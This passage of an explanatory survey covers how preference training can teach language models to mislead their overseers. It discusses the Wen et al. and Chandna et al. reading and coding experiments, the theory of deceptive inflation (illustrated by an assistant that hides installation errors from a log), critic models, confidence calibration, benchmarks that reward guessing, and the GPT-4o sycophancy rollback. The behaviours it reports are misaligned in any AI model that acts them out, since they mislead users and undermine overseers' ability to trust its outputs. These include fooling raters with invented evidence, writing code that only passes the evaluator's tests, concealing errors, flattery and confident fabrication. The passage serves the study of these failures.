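The evaluators' written reasons show what persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained version defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The trained version also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong option. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

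The trained programming model wrote code that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried but failed many of the official ones. On one problem, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. These programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

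The researchers tried to catch these faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but the probe for the new model did little better than chance. One possible reason is that a model trained to sabotage has to represent which code is bad, while a model that represents its faulty program as working may have no such signal for a probe to find.

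### The missing story

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll described their attempt to build on this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and got the original pattern, in which the proxy reward went up and accuracy went slightly down. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time, before any reinforcement learning.

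The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story.

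An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without a story. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received a fragment of it, so readers could hardly have guessed that the reward models saw none of the story.

The formula for the trained model's probabilities shows what a reward like this would do. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 30% of its answers, right and wrong alike, come with a persuasive argument. Without the story, a reward model can score persuasiveness but has no direct way to score correctness. If it favors persuasive arguments by 60 to 40, their share rises from 30% to 76% at β = 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the rise is the same among right and wrong answers. Accuracy stays at 50%, but people accept more of the wrong answers. This is roughly what Wen and colleagues found,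 although the reward in this example doesn't favor answers for being wrong.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three changes. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2, which could not take in such long inputs, with Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts to make the language model reason before choosing an answer and to tell the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward and accuracy increased together, and the reward hacking disappeared.

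### What the re-examination leaves open

In a control run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as the proxy rising while accuracy falls, was also absent from this run, so the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove it. This result does not support their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. They did not test the model and prompts separately, but they argue that either explanation would make the original result look fragile.

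Chandna and colleagues' definition also matters, because the original complaint was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat, and a run with flat accuracy could still produce more convincing wrong answers. Only a study with human evaluators could settle whether it did, and they did not repeat the original one. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, even though it had no access to the story either. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which was near the limit of their academic budget.

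They looked only briefly at the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. They think these limits could explain part of the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of it.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that withholding the article from the reward model simulates realistic supervision, because a person in a hurry cannot check a long article. Earlier experiments had also hidden the passage from human judges. They added that many training frameworks shorten inputs and that smaller companies may not be able to afford long ones. They also said they had never prompted, trained or rewarded their model to deceive people. They described the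 work as a "model organism", meaning a model with a built-in flaw that researchers create to study it.

The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. Someone with three minutes and the passage on screen can at least search for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two models. The reply also describes the study differently from the paper, which presented the misleading behavior as the product of "standard, innocuous practices".

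Nothing in the re-examination casts doubt on what the evaluators saw or decided. People with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with less than half before training. The experiment therefore shows that optimizing against a proxy that lacks important information can produce errors that also fool people, but not that ordinary RLHF does this on reading questions, since a developer would normally give both models the text. The programming result is less affected by the re-examination, but its proxy was a pair of easy tests, so it is evidence about weak checks in general more than about human preferences.

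Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from their users' feedback.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a newer paper, reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect score from evaluators by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These figures describe the wording of answers and do not measure how often people came to believe something false, which the disputed experiment tried to find out.

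### When the rater sees less than the model

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened, a condition called partial observability. In one example, a chatbot searches the web and reads the pages it finds, but the user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down sees only the answer.

In their theory, the model knows the full situation, while the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever seems better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF then maximizes how good the model's behavior looks. For any way of behaving, on average,

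apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

where overestimation is the amount by which the rater rates the behavior too highly, and underestimation the amount by which the rater rates it too low.

If the behavior that looks best to the rater differs from the behavior that is best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value. By the equation, the rater must then overestimate it more than it does the best behavior, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first effect deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification because the model has sacrificed real performance to make a better impression. This is their main theorem, and it holds whenever the same situation always looks the same to the rater. Deception here means only that the model systematically produces false beliefs because doing so is rewarded, whether or not it intends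 to deceive.

They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. In the first example, the assistant can add a command that discards error messages. If the installation then fails and the log shows nothing, a trusting rater assumes that the assistant never attempted that step, which seems better than a failure. Training then teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In the second example, a successful installation normally logs nothing, but a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant skipped the job. Training then teaches the assistant to print long logs that the rater doesn't want to read. Telling raters to be more skeptical can therefore replace one fault with the other.

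If developers knew exactly what raters believe when they see a given log, they could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed every time, a corrected version found the best behavior in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices were equally compatible with a reward that favored hiding errors, so no amount of feedback could have ruled out that reward. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated rater's.

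The theory fits the dispute less neatly than it first appears to, because it assumes that the model sees everything.

| Case | Does the model have the facts? | Does the source of the reward have them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading task | Seldom | No | Accuracy flat, wrong answers more convincing |
| Chandna and colleagues, corrected run | Yes | Yes | Accuracy up from 49% to 72% |
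| Lang and colleagues, theory | Yes | Only in part | Predicts deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if the best-looking behavior is not the best |

The corrected run is weakly consistent with the theory, since answers that look good should more often be good when nothing is hidden. The original reading experiment falls outside the theory because a model that has not seen the story cannot hide its contents. Neither experiment gave the full passage to the language model while withholding it from the reward model. That combination would test the prediction directly and is closest to how people use AI agents, which may read hundreds of files and then report to someone who reads one page.

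### More time and more votes

If raters miss errors because they see too little, developers could give them more time, more colleagues or better tools, though more time does not always help enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers to review short pieces of code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, five times the limit in the disputed experiment. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. The researchers' main explanations were that the contractors wrote short reviews, did not know some programming libraries and faced some difficult bugs.

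Adding raters helps if most of them are right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checking factual claims were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote. But a majority vote amplifies a mistake that most raters share. If five people independently judge a wrong answer and each has a 41.0% chance of accepting it, as in the reading task before reinforcement learning, the majority accepts it about 33% of the time. With the 65.1% chance measured after reinforcement learning, the majority accepts it about 77% of the time.

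Researchers relied on careful experts to establish the truth, but Wen and colleagues consider untimed expert review too expensive for large-scale training. Experts also disagree on some questions.

### AI critics

Another approach is to train a model to point out errors to the rater. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), an early version helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found alone. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built a stronger one called CriticGPT. They trained it with RLHF, so, as with any model trained this way, raters might reward criticisms that merely sounded right. To reduce this danger, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and recorded them, so that when they compared critiques, they knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should mention.

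Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer trivial complaints and fewer invented bugs. Invented bugs were still common, and they could lead a rater to mark down correct code.

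The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic found a problem, second raters who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged, but picking out suspicious answers is useful in itself.

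McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better model, because they considered it too expensive to collect data and train twice, once with the critic and once without. They warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own, which RLHF would then optimize for.

People may also be able to judge a critique when they cannot judge the original answer, and a critique of that critique may be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports one test on school mathematics in which a model answered 46% of questions correctly. People were right 53% of the time when they judged its answers and 56% of the time when they judged critiques of those answers, which is a small gain. In another mathematics test with a larger model, people's confidence rose from 2.19 to 3.63 over successive levels of critique, but this is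 an improvement only if their accuracy rose to match.

### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help make raters more accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had careful raters establish whether each was accurate. They then built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than ordinary raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for majority votes by people working without help. Letting people decide those sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

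Ten separate groups of raters then judged the difficult sentences, and nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only the raters who saw search results and quoted evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, did significantly better overall than raters without help, judging 73.3% of sentences correctly compared with 69.3%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 84 to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a debate, made no detectable difference.

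The evaluators in the disputed reading experiment had a passage they could not finish in the time allowed and a fluent argument for one option, which put them in much the same position as the raters who saw reasoning and a verdict. The fact-checking results suggest that the evaluators might have done better with relevant quotations and no argument, though nobody has tried this on answers from a model trained to win approval.

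Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters judged the difficult sentences. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the assisted ratings came later and from the same pool of people. In a final round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. By then, showing them evidence made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

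## GPT-4 and later models: what preference training does to confidence

People who can't check an answer often judge it by how sure it sounds. This works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence was an excellent guide before preference training and a worse one afterward. This decline could occur even if raters never made a mistake, so raters who like confident answers aren't necessarily to blame.

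### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then answers 40 questions with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). It is overconfident by 15 points on the first group and calibrated on the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

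A model can be well calibrated but too inaccurate to be useful. For example, one that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence every time has an ECE of about zero.

A model's confidence can mean the probability the network assigns to an answer, the number the model outputs when asked how confident it is, or the tone of its writing, which is all most users see.

Pretraining encourages calibrated probabilities, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one of them is right 70% of the time in similar cases. A model that gives this answer a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives the answer 99%, the average loss rises to 1.39. Statisticians call a loss like this "proper", meaning that reporting the true probabilities minimizes it.

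### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the post-trained model on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers grouped the answer options by the probability each model gave to their letters (A, B, C or D), then checked how often the options in each group were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the probabilities and the actual share of correct options, was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it.

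Preference training made GPT-4 less calibrated but not less knowledgeable. The models before and after this training did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The later one did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular myths, although OpenAI had not checked whether its preference data contained any of those questions.

The probabilities a model assigns to answer letters have little to do with ordinary use, because they do not show whether the model will express uncertainty when it writes a paragraph. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of human votes, because OpenAI withheld most details of the training and it also included automatic rewards for correct refusals.

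*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the training stages better by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. It measures confidence over the meanings of answers instead of answer letters. The base model and a version trained only on demonstrations, both trained with a proper loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated.

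The loss of calibration is not always severe. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam questions where it gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% at similar confidence.

Much of the lost calibration can be recovered. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. After a statistical correction to the raw confidence scores, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested. The raw scores already distinguished answers that were more likely to be correct from those that were less likely, but their scale was wrong.

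### Overconfidence with perfect raters

The formula for a trained model's probabilities shows how preference training can harm calibration even when raters are always right. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of two-option questions, so that answer is right 70% of the time. Raters know the correct answers and always choose them. The reward model has no more information than the language model, so on a new question it cannot tell whether the top answer is wrong. Its best prediction is a 70% chance that raters will prefer that answer.

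Training on that reward raises the favorite's probability from 70% to 84% at β = 1, and to 99.4% at β = 0.2. The favorite is still right only 70% of the time, so at β = 0.2 the model is badly overconfident. But its share of correct answers also rises, from 58% to almost 70%, because it almost never picks its second choice.

GPT-4's calibration error therefore says little about whether raters like confident answers. An experiment on the raters themselves is better evidence.

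### How tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked crowdworkers to check 900 outputs for ten kinds of error. The outputs were summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Other crowdworkers gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less.

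The researchers then varied the models' tone with hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Two other instructions varied the complexity of the language, one asking for short words suitable for a child and the other for an expert's technical terms. Crowdworkers checked the outputs for errors and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

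| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious outputs, fewer in the ordinary ones, and the fewest in the assertive ones. The researchers found the opposite order. The cautious outputs were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The complexity of the language had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

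These figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% under the cautious instruction. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per instruction themselves, so a rate of 12.5% represents a handful of errors, and they acknowledge that their judgments are not strictly unbiased. Still, their findings differ greatly from the crowdworkers' under every instruction, and most of all for the assertive outputs.

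More assertive outputs also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say this could mean either that people like assertiveness or that good answers seem assertive.

Their evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive is much weaker, and they call it preliminary. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. But the models differed in size and training data, and Command had also been trained on preference scores, using a different method. The researchers suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.

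Llama 2 was sometimes cautious too. When asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it warned that home production might be illegal and recommended other drinks. This response and InstructGPT's hedging suggest that preference training can make a model more cautious or more assertive, depending on what its raters are told to reward.

### Reward models that prefer high numbers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for a similar bias. They took pairs of answers with a known preference and added a line to each answer stating its confidence from 0 to 10. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 over the one with a score of 0 to 3, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better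 answer had the low one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often.

Preference datasets rarely contain such numbers, so the reward models must have picked up the bias indirectly. It plausibly comes from raters' trust in assertive writing, but the experiment does not show this. The models could also have learned from ordinary text that high scores usually indicate something good.

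Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model on extra comparisons, in which high confidence wins when it is attached to the preferred answer and loses when it is attached to the rejected one. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, scores the answer by itself, and then adjusts the score:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

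An answer that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 if it scores 1 point above the average and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.21 after training on demonstrations, 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, 0.12 after RLHF with a retrained reward model, and 0.05 after RLHF with an adjusted score. Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary RLHF are mixed. It improved calibration on this test and several others, although they write that it makes calibration worse. One reason for the improvement may be that accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, since a model that nearly always states high confidence becomes better calibrated simply by being right more often.

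Both corrections still use raters' approval as a sign of correctness, so if raters preferred a false answer, the model would learn to state it with more confidence.

### Schulman's argument about imitation

In an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the development of ChatGPT, partly blamed an earlier stage of training. Berkeley News described the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it in more detail.

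Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, *Solo*. If the base model has already learned this fact, imitating the demonstration teaches it to report what it has learned, but if it hasn't, imitation teaches it to guess a plausible title. A demonstration with the answer "I don't know" can cause the opposite problem by teaching a model to withhold an answer it has learned. The people who write demonstrations cannot see which facts the model has learned, so they cannot reliably avoid either problem.

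Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model writes its own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong and get low scores, while recalled ones get high scores, so the model can learn when to stop guessing. Goldberg (2023), a computer scientist who restated the argument in a widely read post, suggests a large reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining, and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning rewards only what a model already says, so a developer would first use demonstrations to teach it to say "I don't know". The model might learn to say this too often.

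Human votes imply a reward of this kind, though nobody sets it on purpose. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" by 95 to 5, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer by 90 to 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps in reward are ln 19 = 2.94 and ln 9 = 2.20. Ignoring the KL penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 2.20 / (2.94 + 2.20), or 43%.

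If the raters catch fewer errors and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer by only 60 to 40, the threshold drops to 12%. If they prefer a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, guessing is always the better strategy. The crowdworkers in the experiment on tone may have been close to this preference, since they objected more to refusals than to factual errors, although declining a request is not quite the same as admitting ignorance.

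According to The Decoder, Schulman recognized this weakness, saying that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also thought that ranking two answers gives too weak a signal when the answers are long, such as a hundred lines of code that may contain a single mistake. He thought that letting models look up and cite sources would partly help, though models with web access still make errors.

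### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact) to pretraining and to the tests that developers use. Its argument about pretraining applies even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the easier task, though imperfectly, by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. A model that has not learned a particular birthday cannot tell the true date from the other 364, so it will misjudge many such statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice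 its rate of misjudgment.

For facts without a pattern, a base model's minimum error rate is about equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. According to the earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), pretraining creates no statistical pressure toward errors on facts that appear many times, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic.

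A well-calibrated model may therefore make up facts frequently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation reveals uncertainty that no single reply expresses. Schulman's argument is also compatible with the good calibration of the Mistral model trained on demonstrations, because a model can assign sensible probabilities to ten film titles and still state one of them without expressing doubt.

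Kalai and colleagues also cite some evidence for Schulman's argument. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on new facts could reduce hallucinations at first but increased them later.

### Tests that reward guessing

Preference training should in principle teach models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails because the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

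If two models can answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, the one that abstains on the other 40 scores 60. The one that guesses makes 30 false statements on average, but a leaderboard would rank it higher because its average score is 70.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. Under their scoring, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

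| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 25% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the earlier example would average 40 points and the model that abstains would still get 60. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such penalties because they think developers will give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

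The mathematics of the scoring is not in doubt, but it is less certain that these tests explain how models behave. A benchmark changes a model only if developers train on similar scoring or use the results to choose between versions. Developers probably do both, but the size of the effect is unknown. A revised version of the paper, published in *Nature*, states the claim about tests in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

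### Abstention in 2026

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they guess. The website Live in the Future lists results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, for three leading models from earlier in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same. Their "hallucination rates" were 86%, 36% and 50%, respectively.

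GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% seems to be the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, with abstentions making up the rest, because it can't have answered 86% of all questions wrong if its accuracy was 57%. On that reading, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and abstained on 6%, while Claude gave wrong answers to about 15% and abstained on 28%. Gemini gave wrong answers to about 21% and abstained on about the same share.

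Under the usual scoring, the three models would tie. With a one-point penalty for errors, they would get about 20, 42 and 36 points per 100 questions. The accuracies for Claude and Gemini are approximate, so these scores are too. They also don't show which part of each company's training caused the differences.

Some newer methods build the penalty into training. *TruthRL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, rewards correct answers, penalizes false ones and accepts "I don't know" when the model is uncertain, much as Goldberg suggested. It reduced wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks.

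A reward can also encourage a model to state its confidence honestly. One such reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the square of the difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 points if it states 70%, 0.40 if it states 100%, and 0.45 if it states 50%. An honest model's average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it still earns the most by choosing the likeliest answer.

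If the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared, a model can score better by giving an answer it expects to be false. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average, while an answer that is almost certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 1%, scores −0.05.

### What raters are responsible for

Raters most influence whether a model answers when it is unsure and how certain it sounds. If they overlook errors in assertive text and mark down admissions of ignorance, their ratings favor confident guesses. Better raters would not help a model recall a birthday that appears only once in its training text, or stop optimization from inflating the probability of the most likely answer.

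Nobody has measured how much raters contribute to confident errors in deployed models. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on votes from raters who checked every claim and the other on votes from raters who didn't, and then compare how often each copy stated a falsehood when it could have abstained. Developers would share responsibility for any difference, since they decide how much time raters get and what to tell them about judging "I don't know" answers.

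Penalizing wrong answers directly would remove most of the raters' influence on questions with known answers. But a legal opinion or a medical explanation has no answer key, so someone has to notice an error before training can penalize it, and a confident tone makes people less likely to notice.

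## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

People tend to reward agreement as well as confidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Earlier models had also been sycophantic, but this time OpenAI said which changes to the training reward it suspected of causing the problem.

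### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

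OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, and blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". A second explanation three days later described the training. GPT-4o first learns from demonstrations, then goes through reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

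Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores higher than a flattering one on the primary reward by the equivalent of a 60–40 vote, a gap of 0.41, while the flattering answer scores higher on the thumbs data by the equivalent of 70–30, a gap of 0.85. If the thumbs data get 10% of the total weight, the candid answer still has the higher combined reward, and training at β = 0.2 cuts the share of flattering answers from 30% to about 10%. If they get 40%, the flattering answer's combined reward is higher by 0.10, and the same training raises its share from 30% to 41%. The flattering answer overtakes the candid one when the thumbs data reach about a third of the weight. OpenAI did not disclose its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

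### Why the tests did not stop it

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B tests liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

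The A/B tests were not an independent check because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups. The model was likely to do well on those measures whether or not its answers had improved.

OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial stage for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer users more control over ChatGPT's personality. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target than a quick click, but it is still a form of approval, since someone can be happy for months with a model that keeps confirming a false belief.

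### Clicks from users and votes from raters

A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is usually judging one answer to their own question, with no guidance on what to reward. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, followed written instructions and mostly compared answers to other people's prompts. A user may click thumbs-up because the answer was correct or only because it was pleasant to read. A user who already believes something false will also find it hard to notice the error when the model confirms it.

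Shapira and colleagues conjecture for this last reason that a reward will favor agreement more strongly if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. They did not test this, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta published relevant data in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets went along with the user, and also graded whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

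| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the Chatbot Arena users did not favor agreement more than the crowdworkers did. But when someone made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the Arena users favored agreement far more than the other two groups. This fits the conjecture, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. None of the datasets includes thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

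The overall gaps were small, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the agreement that people preferred was appropriate, because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that people generally prefer flattery. They add that even from good votes, a model could still learn that agreement earns reward without learning to check whether the user is right.

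### How often an agreeable falsehood wins

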